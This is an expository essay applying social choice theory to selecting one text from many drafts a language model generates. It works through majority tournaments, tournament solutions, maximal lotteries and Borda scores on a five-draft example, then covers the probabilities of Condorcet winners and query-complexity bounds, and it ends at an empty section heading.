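# Majority-based choice among an unlimited number of generated texts

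## Majority tournaments and the rules for choosing from them

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its classical results start from a short list of candidates, but a language model can keep writing new ones. Suppose a residents' association wants a paragraph stating its position on a new bus lane, and a model will draft as many versions as requested. The members disagree, each will read only a handful of drafts, and the association must issue one text on behalf of everyone. The Habermas machine, an existing system of this kind, drafts group statements from members' opinions and selects one by voting. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, treat this kind of decision as a choice from a practically infinite set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social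 Choice Perspectives*, call the space of responses "effectively unbounded".

A short calculation supports both descriptions. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds about 100,000 of them. A paragraph of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, therefore has 100,000^200, or 10^1,000, possible versions. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, sensible paragraphs.

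So the group works with a sample. For a fixed prompt, the model's generator distribution D gives the probability of each response (candidate text). The group draws m responses from D, called the slate, and compares them.

### From ballots to a tournament

P(y,z) is the share of the n voters who prefer response y to response z. The margin of y over z is the share who prefer y minus the share who prefer z, which equals 2P(y,z) − 1. The gap is half the margin, P(y,z) − 1/2. If 60 percent of voters prefer y, the margin is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1.

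If the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two responses, every pair of responses has a majority winner. The majority tournament is a graph with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. A response with arrows to all the others is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should always win. A majority cycle is a loop in which each response beats the next. A tournament solution is a rule that takes a tournament and returns a non-empty set of best responses.

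Pairwise majorities are a natural place to start because, as *Tournament Solutions* by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein notes, almost all common voting rules agree with majority rule when there are only two options. With three or more options, majority preferences can form cycles. McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern of majority preferences between pairs can come from voters who each rank the options consistently. His proof adds two voters for each pair, who agree on that pair but order every other pair in opposite ways, so their votes cancel out everywhere else. For m options, this takes at most m(m − 1) voters, and later work reduced the number to the order of m/log m.

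Five voters and five drafts are enough to show the difficulty.

| Number of voters | Ballot, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 1 | d, a, e, b, c |
| 2 | c, e, b, d, a |

Counting each pair gives the number of voters, out of five, who prefer the row to the column:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **b** | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |
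| **d** | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| **e** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

A majority prefers draft a to b, b to d, and d to a. Every draft loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. These majority comparisons form a tournament that Brandt and colleagues use to show how the standard rules differ.

### Six rules on one example

The Smith set, or top cycle, is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat every response outside it. Here it contains all five drafts, because they form a single loop: a beats c, c beats e, e beats b, b beats d, and d beats a. A sixth draft that all five voters ranked last would fall outside. The set excludes only responses that lose to every one of its members, and it can even keep a response when every voter prefers the same alternative.

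A response's Copeland score is the share of the other responses that it beats. Draft a beats three of the other four, so it scores 0.75. Drafts b, c and d score 0.5 and e scores 0.25, so a has the highest score and is the Copeland winner. The score doesn't depend on which responses a draft beats or how close the votes were.

The uncovered set is more selective than the Smith set. One response covers another if it beats everything that the other beats. Draft e beats only b, while a beats b, c and e, so a covers e. No other response is covered, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. Equivalently, an uncovered response beats every rival either directly or through one intermediary, and this description is easier to defend to a losing side. If someone objects that a beats c, the reply is that c beats d and d beats a. No such reply is available for e, because only d beats a and e loses to d. An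 uncovered response also has no rival that is better for everybody. Brandt and Geist showed in 2014 that the uncovered set is the largest tournament solution with this property.

A chain is a group of responses with no cycle among them, so one member, its head, beats all the rest. A response belongs to the Banks set if it heads a chain and no response outside that chain beats every member. Draft a heads {a, b, c}, b heads {b, c, d}, c heads {c, d, e}, and d heads {d, a, e}, and in each case neither outsider beats all three members. Draft e can head only {e} or {e, b}, and a beats both e and b, so the Banks set is again {a, b, c, d}. If a committee takes drafts one at a time, with each winner meeting the next draft, and its members vote with later rounds in mind, the final winner is always in the Banks set. Each draft in the set wins under some order.

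Deciding whether a given response belongs to the Banks set is computationally hard in general (NP-complete, even with five voters), but a single pass through the slate is enough to find one member. Each response is added to a chain if it beats everything already there, and the last one added is in the Banks set. In alphabetical order, the pass adds a, skips b and c, adds d, and skips e, so it returns d.

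The maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the texts instead of choosing one. It can be set up as a game in which two players each pick a draft. The row player's payoff is the number of voters who prefer that player's draft minus the number who prefer the other. Dividing these net votes by five gives the margins.

| Row player picks | against a | against b | against c | against d | against e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
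| **draft a** | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **draft b** | −1 | 0 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| **draft c** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| **draft d** | +1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| **draft e** | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

One player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, so von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) applies: there is a way of randomising that does not lose on average to anything. Such a distribution p satisfies, for every response z,

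Σ p(y) (2P(y,z) − 1) ≥ 0, summing over all y in the slate.

A lottery with all its weight on the cycle a, b, d breaks even against a if p(d) = p(b), against b if p(a) = 3p(d), and against d if p(a) = 3p(b). Since the weights add up to one, p(a) = 3/5 and p(b) = p(d) = 1/5. This lottery also beats the two drafts with no weight, c by an average of 3/5 + 1/5 − 3/5 = 1/5 of a net vote and e by 3/5 − 1/5 + 1/5 = 3/5. It loses to no draft on average, so it is a maximal lottery. With an odd number of voters, there is only one maximal lottery.

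On average, 52 percent of voters prefer a draft drawn from the lottery to c, 56 percent prefer it to e, and voters split evenly between it and a, b or d. No single draft does as well. But the guarantee holds only before the draw. The lottery picks d one time in five, and four of the association's five members prefer b to d.

This lottery has two versions. One uses the margins themselves, while the other, used by several authors, replaces each margin with its sign, so that a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win. In the example, the sign version gives a, b and d a probability of one third each. The set of responses with positive probability in the sign version is called the bipartisan set. Brandt and colleagues warn against reading the sign version's probabilities as measures of quality, because a rule that selects the most probable response can drop a winner after that winner has gained support.

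Borda's rule picks the response with the highest Borda score, which is the chance that a random voter prefers that response to a randomly drawn other one. Adding up the rows of the vote table and dividing by 20 gives 0.60 for c, 0.55 for a and for b, and 0.40 for d and for e. The Borda winner is therefore c, even though it loses to both a and b and has no weight in the maximal lottery. It wins because its two victories are 4–1 and its two defeats are narrow. One can fairly call that a virtue, since c has broad support. But because the rule counts the size of each victory and defeat, it can also pass over a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, then x beats each rival 3–2, yet y has the higher Borda score.

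The more serious problem for generated text is that a Borda score depends on which opponents are included. Suppose the model had produced three wordings of b instead of one, with the voters indifferent among them and a tie counting as half a vote. Draft a would then get 17 of 30 possible votes and c would get 16, so the winner would change from c to a even though no voter's preferences had changed. In general, the opponents come from D, so the Borda score depends on both the voters and the generator.

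### How the sets nest

On every tournament, the Copeland winners, the Banks set and the bipartisan set all lie inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the Smith set. If there is a Condorcet winner, all of these rules select it and nothing else. The margin version of the lottery also puts all its weight inside the Smith set, because a lottery with any weight outside would lose on average to its own part inside. Borda's rule has none of these guarantees, but Döring and Peters (2024) note in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* that Borda winners belong to a weighted uncovered set, in which one response covers another if it beats the other and does at least as well against every third response.

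The uncovered and Banks sets coincide in the five-draft example, but they can differ when there are seven or more responses. Some of these rules can even select entirely different responses. In one tournament with 13 responses, no Copeland winner is in the Banks set. For decades nobody knew whether the Banks set and the bipartisan set always share a member. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) showed that they don't, using a tournament of 36 responses in which 27 form the Banks set and the other nine form the bipartisan set. Each of the nine beats 19 others, and each of the 27 beats 17. Cases like this take deliberate construction, so they are weak evidence about ordinary slates, but they show that these rules are not interchangeable.

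The larger sets also fail to narrow the choice when majorities have no structure. In a tournament with arrows drawn by coin flips, the Smith, uncovered and Banks sets almost always contain every response once m is large, while the bipartisan set contains half of them on average. Real preferences are far more orderly, and Brandt and colleagues expect the rules to narrow the choice much more in practice.

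### The case for the lottery, and against it

The best argument for accepting a random draw comes from two consistency requirements. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a certain lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Composition-consistency applies to clones, which are responses that appear next to each other on every ballot. If several clones replace one response, the probabilities of the other responses should not change, and the clones should divide their share as the rule would if they were the only options. In the five-draft example, with any number of cloned wordings of b, draft a keeps its 3/5 and the wordings of b share 1/5.

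Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that under mild conditions such as continuity, the margin version of maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. No rule that returns plain sets of winners can satisfy both. Borda's rule satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. The same is true of random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. The maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, while random dictatorship does so in nearly every election.

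The original proof describes an electorate by fractions of voters. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the theorem to finite numbers of voters. Their version requires an infinite universe of possible alternatives, which suits generated text well. If the universe is finite but contains at least five alternatives, other rules also pass the test. Each slate is still finite, so although the theorem covers every slate a model could produce, it does not define a lottery over everything the model could write.

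I would not rely too heavily on the clone property, however, because it applies only to exact clones. Language models produce near-duplicates, which differ in wording but mean almost the same thing, and some voters will rank a third text between them. Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicates can shift the maximal lottery however similar they are. For example, suppose x beats y by 51 to 49 percent, so that x has probability 1. Then suppose we add x′, a near-copy of x that beats x by 51 to 49 and loses to y by the same score. The three form a cycle with equal margins, so each receives probability 1/3, and y has gone from 0 to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives the most extreme form of this jump, in which a third response creates a cycle with two responses that had split the voters two to one.

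Researchers also disagree about whether a rule should ignore copies. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 neutral statements, interchangeable to the voters, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that ignores copies selects it. (They criticize the Schulze rule, a clone-proof voting method, but the maximal lottery would also choose the insult with probability 1.) They would instead let the minority block the insult because it is rare under D. They take the 99 copies as evidence of where neutral ground lies, whereas composition-consistency treats them as an accident of sampling. Which view is right depends on whether the voters have reason to accept D as neutral, which axioms about ballots cannot determine.

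### Three kinds of sampling and three kinds of guarantee

In the five-draft example, every voter ranked every draft. Realistic versions of the problem have gaps in up to three places, and the mathematics differs for each.

A slate of sampled responses is a draw from D, so it may not include the best text for the group. If the model writes a response only once in a million draws, a slate of a hundred will almost never include it, even if that response beats everything else the model could write.

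Sampling voters means estimating P(y,z) from a few people. A duel is one noisy comparison, such as the answer of one randomly chosen voter. In the example, a beats b by 3–2, so b wins a duel between them 40 percent of the time. Enough duels will recover the direction of the arrow, but the maximal lottery also depends on the sizes of the margins. Suppose one of the two voters with the ballot c, e, b, d, a switches to d, a, e, b, c. No arrow changes direction, but the lottery goes from 3/5 on a and 1/5 on d to 1/5 on a and 3/5 on d. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) identifies the same sensitivity to the mix of voters and proposes lotteries that optimise for the worst plausible mix. Borda winners can be just as fragile. If one voter reverses a single preference, between c and a, then a overtakes c.

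A group that samples pairs leaves some comparisons out. A slate of 16 texts has 120 pairs, and a slate of 1,000 has 499,500. In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Dey (2018) isolates the effect of missing comparisons by assuming that each query reveals the true majority for one pair, and counts the queries that each rule needs in the worst case.

A guarantee means something different when the answers are sampled. Under an exact guarantee, the output is what the rule would return if every arrow were known. Dey's results are exact and apply to a fixed, finite slate with reliable answers. When the answers come from random voters, there is always some chance of a misleading sample, so the usual guarantee is that the output is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

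Neither promise covers responses outside the slate. A guarantee that does must allow exceptions, measured by D, so that no response beats the chosen one apart from a share ε of what the generator writes. A Condorcet winner of a slate of 100 could still lose to 3 percent of the model's output. The exceptions are necessary because no finite sample can rule out a rival that the model almost never writes. Chooi and colleagues include the same kind of allowance in their standard, which sets how large a part of D a group of voters must jointly prefer to block a text. With high probability over the sampling, their algorithm returns a text that no group can block, up to an allowance of ε.

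## When a majority winner exists among very many responses

If a finite slate without ties has no Condorcet winner, it must contain a majority cycle. Every response in such a slate loses to some other, so we can start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the slate is finite, we eventually return to a response we have already visited, which completes a cycle. The converse is false. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes that an election can have a Condorcet winner even though its majority relation is not transitive, because the winner may beat every response in a cycle among the others.

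If the responses never run out, the walk need not come back, and a winner can be missing even though nobody disagrees.

### Two infinite examples

Suppose the responses are the positive integers and every voter prefers the larger of any two. The integers could be the number of supporting examples in a draft, for readers who always want one more. There is no cycle, but every integer k loses unanimously to k + 1. There is no Smith set, because for every k the integers from k upward beat all those below k, so no smallest set beats everything outside it. There is also no maximal lottery, because for any lottery some integer is larger than the lottery's pick with probability close to 1, and every voter prefers the larger integer.

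Drawing responses from a generator removes most of the difficulty. Suppose D produces the integer k with probability 2^(−k). Every slate then has a winner, its largest number, and the integer 7 loses to only 1/128 of the generator's output. Other distributions behave similarly, because a new draw exceeds the largest of m earlier draws with probability at most 1/(m + 1). A guarantee that allows a share ε of exceptions is therefore easy to meet. Real models also have a limit on output length, so their set of responses is very large but finite.

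The second example is worse. Place the responses on a circle of circumference 1 and spread the voters evenly around it. Each voter walks clockwise from her own position and ranks the responses in the order in which she meets them. She prefers y to x only if she starts between x and y on the clockwise arc from x to y, so

P(x,y) = 1 − (clockwise distance from x to y).

For any response x, a rival 0.01 behind it wins 99 percent of the voters, and a rival 0.001 behind it wins 99.9 percent. Every response therefore loses to some other response by a margin as close to unanimity as one likes. Each response also loses to the responses on half of the circle, so if D is uniform, allowing for exceptions does not help unless they cover half of the model's output.

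The uniform lottery ties with every response, which no single response comes close to doing. The clockwise distance from a random response to any fixed x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the lottery wins an average share of 1/2 against x.

Even small slates often have no Condorcet winner. A response on the circle beats every response in the half-circle ahead of it, so a slate of m randomly placed responses has a Condorcet winner only if they all fit into one half-circle. The probability of this is m/2^(m−1), which is 31 percent for five responses and 2 percent for ten.

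### Random rankings from a small panel

The circle is a deliberately awkward electorate. Social choice theorists have a more neutral benchmark, the impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws a ranking and all m! rankings are equally likely. They have mostly applied it to elections with few candidates and many voters, where winners are common. With three options and a very large electorate, Harrison-Trainor (2022) puts the chance of avoiding a cycle at 91.23 percent. Generated text often involves few voters and many candidates, because the panel has a fixed size n = 2ℓ − 1 while the number of responses keeps growing.

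Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968, from numerical evidence, that the chance of a majority winner falls to zero as the number of responses, m, grows. May (1971), in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting*, proved this for every panel of three or more voters, with an upper bound of order m^(−1/2), and noted that the chance falls very slowly when the panel is small. He also found that going from three responses to four exactly doubles the chance of no winner, whatever the number of voters.

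For an odd panel, counting cyclic trios confirms the doubling. Let p be the chance that three given responses form a cycle. Four responses contain four trios, so the expected number of cyclic trios is 4p. Exactly one trio is cyclic when a winner beats all three members of a cycle or a loser loses to all three. Reversing all the ballots turns one case into the other, so the two are equally likely. The only other arrangement with a cycle has two cyclic trios and no winner. The expected count, 4p, is therefore twice the chance of no winner, so that chance is 2p.

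The exact speed of the decline remained unknown for panels of more than three until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, proved that the chance of a winner is

C_ℓ · m^(−(ℓ−1)/ℓ),

up to an error of order (ln m)^(1/ℓ)/m. The exponent is 1/2 for three voters and 2/3 for five, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows.

In the proof, each voter gives each response an independent random score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. This produces uniformly random rankings. Suppose one response has scores x₁, …, x_n. A rival beats it by scoring lower with at least ℓ voters. When the scores are small, the probability of this is close to σ_ℓ(x), the sum, over all groups of ℓ voters, of the product of their scores. The m − 1 rivals are independent once these scores are fixed, so the probability that none of them beats the response is close to exp(−m σ_ℓ(x)).

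A response is therefore likely to survive only if σ_ℓ(x) is about 1/m or less, which typically means scores of order m^(−1/ℓ) from all n voters. The chance of n such scores is of order m^(−n/ℓ). Any of the m responses could be the winner, so the chance that a winner exists is of order m^(1 − n/ℓ), which is Sauermann's rate because n = 2ℓ − 1. The constant C_ℓ is the integral of exp(−σ_ℓ) over all non-negative scores. It equals π^(3/2)/2 ≈ 2.78 for three voters and, by numerical integration, about 4.3 for five.

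A winner among 10,000 drafts typically has to rank in about the top 1 percent for all three voters. If the rankings are independent, the expected number of such drafts is 0.01.

Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, proved that for odd panels, beyond the trivial cases, each added response and each added pair of voters strictly lowers the chance of a winner. Their exact integral also gives values where the asymptotic formula is still imprecise. With three voters, a winner exists about 57 percent of the time for 16 responses and 26 percent of the time for 100.

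A Condorcet winner is least likely under a finite version of the circle, in which the responses are numbered and each voter picks a random starting point and ranks them in order from there, returning to the first after the last. Under any distribution, a winner exists whenever ℓ voters share a favourite. On this loop a winner exists only then, because a response can beat its immediate predecessor only with the votes of those who rank it first. Sauermann disproved Gehrlein's earlier claim that completely random rankings were the worst case. The table shows the chance of a Condorcet winner under both models, with the values for random rankings rounded in the last two rows.

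| Responses | Random rankings, 3 voters | Random rankings, 5 voters | Loop, 3 voters | Loop, 5 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 86.1% | 62.5% | 41.4% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

Random rankings come to resemble the circle in one respect. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Winning in the Limit* that with a fixed panel and a growing slate, every response eventually has a rival that all voters, or all but one, prefer. The slate can have to be very large before this happens, however. The scaling argument above bounds the chance of an exception only by a multiple of m^(−1/(n−1)). To reduce this bound by a factor of ten, the slate must become 10,000 times larger with five voters and 10^100 times larger with 101 voters.

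### When some responses are better than others

Uniform rankings treat every response as equally good. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption with the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls at Sauermann's rate, up to logarithmic factors. The result also covers panels with an even number of voters, for which the rate is about 1/m because a response that ties with another is not a Condorcet winner. It also holds when some voters do not fit the model. In a panel of five, for example, one voter may have any ranking, as long as it is independent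 of the others.

The proof uses the set of rivals that each voter ranks above a given response. The response can win only if no rival appears in ℓ of these sets. If the sets are large, some rival almost certainly does, so the response needs unusually small sets to win. The probability that the sets are this small gives the rate.

Liu and colleagues find it surprising that even a heavily favoured response eventually fails to be a majority winner as the slate grows. For example, if one response has a weight of 100 and every other response has a weight of 1, each of three voters prefers the favourite to a given rival with probability 100/101. In a slate of 100, the favourite beats every rival by majority about 97 percent of the time. In a slate of a million, it does so less than 1 percent of the time, because at least two voters will almost certainly prefer some rival to it. The constant in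 the general upper bound grows very quickly with the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, so the theorem gives little information about ordinary slates when quality varies widely. It is more relevant if a capable model's drafts are all about equally good.

As the number of responses grows, cycles become common before majority winners disappear. Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of having no cycle falls exponentially in m, under uniform rankings and under the Luce model with bounded weights. This is easy to see for three voters with uniform rankings. If the slate is divided into separate trios, each is cyclic with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the chance that none is cyclic is 15 percent for 100 responses and 0.3 percent for 300. A cycle matters less to a group than a missing winner, since it may involve only texts that nobody would choose, but any cycle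 prevents a single numerical score from reproducing all the majorities.

### Cycles that take in the whole slate

When uniform rankings from a fixed odd panel produce no winner, the Smith set is also unlikely to be small. Berchenko and Liu (2026) proved in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture* that, for such panels, the Smith set is the entire slate with probability 1 − Θ(m^(−(ℓ−1)/ℓ)), where Θ hides constants that depend only on the panel. When the Smith set is the entire slate, a single majority cycle passes through every response, including those that all the voters rank near the bottom. Bell (1981) had proved the corresponding limit for large electorates in *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle*.

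Smith sets of intermediate size are rare. A Smith set of fixed size s, with s at least 3, has probability of order m^(−s(ℓ−1)/(ℓ+1)). With three voters, a top group of three therefore has probability of order m^(−3/2), compared with m^(−1/2) for a single winner. Sets that contain a fixed fraction of the slate are exponentially unlikely. When the Smith set is not the full slate, it usually either contains a single winner or excludes only a single response that loses to all the others. For three voters, these two events have a combined probability of about 5.6/√m, so among 10,000 drafts the Smith set includes every draft about 94 percent of the time.

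The uncovered set, by contrast, contains only responses that no rival beats unanimously, because if every voter prefers y to x, then y also beats everything that x beats. Few responses in a long slate meet this condition. With uniform rankings, an average of about 49 out of 10,000 do so for three voters and 426 for five. A small panel can therefore discard almost the whole slate using unanimous preferences alone, even when a single majority cycle includes every response.

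The opposite happens when the tournament itself is random. Fey's *Choosing from a Large Tournament* decides each pairwise comparison by a fair coin flip and proves the result mentioned earlier, that the Smith, uncovered and Banks sets all come to include every response. Fey conjectured that random ballots would lead to the same result. That cannot happen with a small fixed panel, for the reason just given, although a very large electorate might behave differently. Condorcet winners are also much rarer in Fey's model. With ten responses, one exists 2 percent of the time under coin flips and about 68 percent of the time with three random voters.

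Counting the possibilities explains the gap. Coin flips can produce any of the 2^4,950 tournaments on 100 responses. Three voters have only (100!)³, or about 2^1,574, possible sets of ballots, so they cannot produce almost all of those tournaments. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) states the general point that a panel of fixed size cannot produce most of the possible majority patterns once the slate is long enough.

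The Smith set and the uncovered set can still include every response when the majority preferences are biased coin flips. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) allows a different probability for each pair of m responses, provided that the results are independent and every response has at least a probability q of beating any other. As m grows, the Smith set almost surely contains every response if q shrinks more slowly than 1/m. If q is of order 1/m, a single response can beat all the others with a probability that does not vanish. The uncovered set almost surely contains every response if q stays above about 1.42√(ln m/m), which is 4.3 percent for 10,000 responses, and it may exclude some if q falls below 0.6√(ln m/m).

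So strong favourites do not guarantee that a rule will be selective when upsets are independent. But a voter's comparisons of texts are not independent, because if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. That link between comparisons allowed three voters to discard most of the slate. Saile and Suksompong themselves cite experiments by Brandt and Seedig in which preference models closer to real data made most rules far more selective than the random-tournament theorems suggest.

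### Opinions along a line

Some patterns of preferences guarantee a majority winner for any slate. Suppose the drafts of the bus-lane statement differ only in how many hours a day the lane should operate. Each resident has a favourite number and likes a draft less the further its number is from that favourite in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in the mid-twentieth century that majority rule produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked, and that the median voter's favourite wins. The median voter and everyone who wants fewer hours form a majority against any draft with more hours, and the same argument works against any draft with fewer.

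The argument holds for any number of drafts. The preferences remain single-peaked on any slate, so if the median voter has a favourite draft on the slate, that draft wins. She has no favourite in the example of the integers, where the preferences fit on a line but have no peak.

The condition is strict, though. For m responses along a given line, only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, give the share as 67 percent for three options, 13 percent for five and 1 percent for seven. They say that practically no political situation has single-peaked preferences for everyone over all the alternatives. One resident who wants the lane either all day or not at all, because part-time rules confuse drivers, is enough to violate the condition.

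A few such voters can overturn only majorities narrower than their own number, so the median draft still defeats proposals that lie far from it. But it may lose to a close neighbour, such as a draft with slightly more hours, because nearly half the voters may already prefer that draft. A small minority of irregular voters can therefore leave a dense slate without an exact winner while barely changing where the best drafts lie.

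### Opinions in several dimensions

When the drafts differ in two respects, such as the hours of operation and the money for enforcement, each draft is a point in a plane, and each voter prefers drafts closer to their own ideal point. If there are three voters and their ideal points form a triangle, every draft loses to some other draft. Any point off the line through the ideal points of voters A and B loses to the nearest point on that line, because that point is closer to both ideal points and A and B are a majority. The same is true for the other two pairs of voters, so an unbeaten draft would have to lie on all three lines at once, and no point does.

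Larger groups have an unbeaten point only in special arrangements, for instance when the voters around it form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions. As Fey summarises it, Charles Plott's 1967 work established that a Condorcet winner almost never exists in such spaces. Richard McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that the resulting cycles generally extend over virtually the whole space, so that between almost any two points there is a path on which a majority supports every step. The proof assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences locally.

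When a group uses a text generator, someone who controls the order of the votes could in principle start from a reasonable draft, propose a series of amendments that each win a majority, and end at almost any text, including one that every member likes less than the first draft. McKelvey concluded that the Smith set is of little use as a rule for choosing in these settings.

Even when no majority winner exists, some response often comes close to being one. By the centrepoint theorem, any set of voters in d dimensions has a point such that every half-space containing it holds at least 1/(d + 1) of them. If preferences depend on straight-line distance, no rival can win more than d/(d + 1) of the voters against that point. In two dimensions, its largest possible defeat is therefore 67 percent to 33, compared with the near-unanimous defeats on the circle. With ten independent dimensions of disagreement,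 the bound rises to 91 percent, so it guarantees little.

The uncovered set also narrows the choice in the spatial model. Its members reach every rival in at most two steps, whereas McKelvey's paths may need many steps to connect an extreme text with a central one. Fey cites McKelvey's 1986 proof that the uncovered set is not the whole space, and simulations by Philippe De Donder in which the uncovered and bipartisan sets gave sharp predictions. According to Fey, these results differ from his own theorem because large random tournaments are almost never compatible with spatial preferences.

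### Do independent rankings resemble opinions about texts?

An obvious objection to the probability results is that people don't rank related texts at random. Sauermann raises it herself, using the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. Someone who likes beaches will tend to rank all the beach houses highly, and some houses are better than others, so real groups usually find something they can agree on. Lin and colleagues also accept that preferences in practice may differ from the impartial culture.

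When many drafts are similar, voters have fewer distinct choices than the number of drafts suggests. Suppose 10,000 drafts express only 20 distinct positions, and each voter ranks all the drafts of one position next to each other. If three voters rank the 20 positions at random, some position beats all the others about 52 percent of the time, compared with a 3 percent chance of a winner among 10,000 unrelated drafts. There may still be cycles among the drafts of the winning position, but the voters may not care which wording they get. The Luce model does not capture this effect because, once the weights are fixed, knowing a voter's opinion of one draft does not help predict her opinion of a near-copy.

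Whether a winner exists depends on how the positions are arranged and where the voters stand among them, not just on how similar the responses are. On the circle, neighbouring responses are next to each other in almost every ranking, yet the chance of a winner is the lowest that any distribution can give. On a line, neighbours are just as close, but a winner is certain. Opinion about a bus lane seems unlikely to form a loop with voters spread evenly around it, but quite likely to involve several dimensions of disagreement.

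It also matters whom the panel represents. In the Luce model, the share of a large population that prefers y to z is λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z), where λ_y and λ_z are the responses' weights. The population's majorities therefore follow the weights, so there are no cycles and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The results of Liu and colleagues concern a fixed panel drawn from such a population, and the panel can lack a winner even when the population has one. If an association has only five members, the panel is the whole electorate, and the electorate has no majority winner. If a company asks five annotators to stand in for millions of users, the lack of a winner may be only sampling noise, and more annotators would help. Under the impartial culture, more voters do not help, because the population is evenly split on every pair.

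The theorems show that a method cannot simply assume a Condorcet winner, because there may be none even when each voter's preferences are consistent, and longer slates can make the problem worse. They don't establish how often this happens with actual prompts and groups. That depends on how many distinct positions a model's drafts express and how the voters divide over them, which can only be determined from recorded preferences.

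## How many reliable comparisons each rule needs

Even if a slate has a majority winner, the group has to find it. Suppose each comparison reveals the true majority, as when the residents' association puts two drafts to a vote of all its members. (If only a sample of voters answers, finding the majority for one pair can take many answers, especially when opinion is close.) A slate of m responses has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so no rule based on majorities needs more comparisons than that. Some rules need far fewer, while others need nearly all of them.

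### Finding or ruling out a Condorcet winner

A knockout bracket uses m − 1 votes, because each vote eliminates one response. Every eliminated response has lost to something, so only the survivor can be a Condorcet winner. If any byes come in the first round, the survivor has already won at least ⌊log₂ m⌋ votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. It then has to face the responses it has not yet met, of which there are at most m − 1 − ⌊log₂ m⌋. The total is at most

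2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2.

For the association's five drafts, this takes at most six of the ten possible votes. In one bracket, d beats e in the first round, then a beats b and c beats d, and a beats c in the final. Draft a has not yet been compared with d or e. It loses to d, so there is no Condorcet winner. The group learns this on the fifth vote if it checks d first, or on the sixth if it starts with e.

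Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan proved in 1997 that no method can do better in the worst case, and Procaccia rediscovered the result in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008). The result holds because an opponent who decides each majority only when the group asks about it could prolong the search. The opponent always lets an unbeaten response defeat one that has already lost. When two unbeaten responses meet, the opponent gives the win to whichever has eliminated fewer rivals so far.

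Under these answers some response always remains unbeaten, so the group cannot conclude that there is no winner. It must eliminate m − 1 responses, which takes m − 1 votes between unbeaten pairs, and it must also see the last one defeat all the others. To bound how many the last one eliminated itself, suppose each unbeaten response has a weight of 2^w, where w is the number of rivals it has eliminated. The weights add up to m at the start. When two unbeaten responses meet, the lighter one wins and doubles its weight while the heavier one drops out, so the total never rises. The survivor's weight is therefore at most m, which means it eliminated at most ⌊log₂ m⌋ rivals. Confirming that it defeats the others takes at least m − 1 − ⌊log₂ m⌋ more votes, so the group needs at least 2m − 2 − ⌊log₂ m⌋ votes in total, the same number as the bracket method.

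With 1,024 responses, the bracket takes 1,023 votes and the checks take up to 1,013, for a total of up to 2,036. The checks often end early when there is no winner. If the survivor loses to a tenth of the responses it has not met, checking them in random order will reveal a defeat after about ten votes. Any method needs at least as many votes as the bracket, even if the group knew the right answer in advance. With m responses, proving that one is the Condorcet winner takes m − 1 votes, and proving that no winner exists takes at least m, because every response must lose at least once and each vote has only one loser.

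### Rules that need nearly every pair

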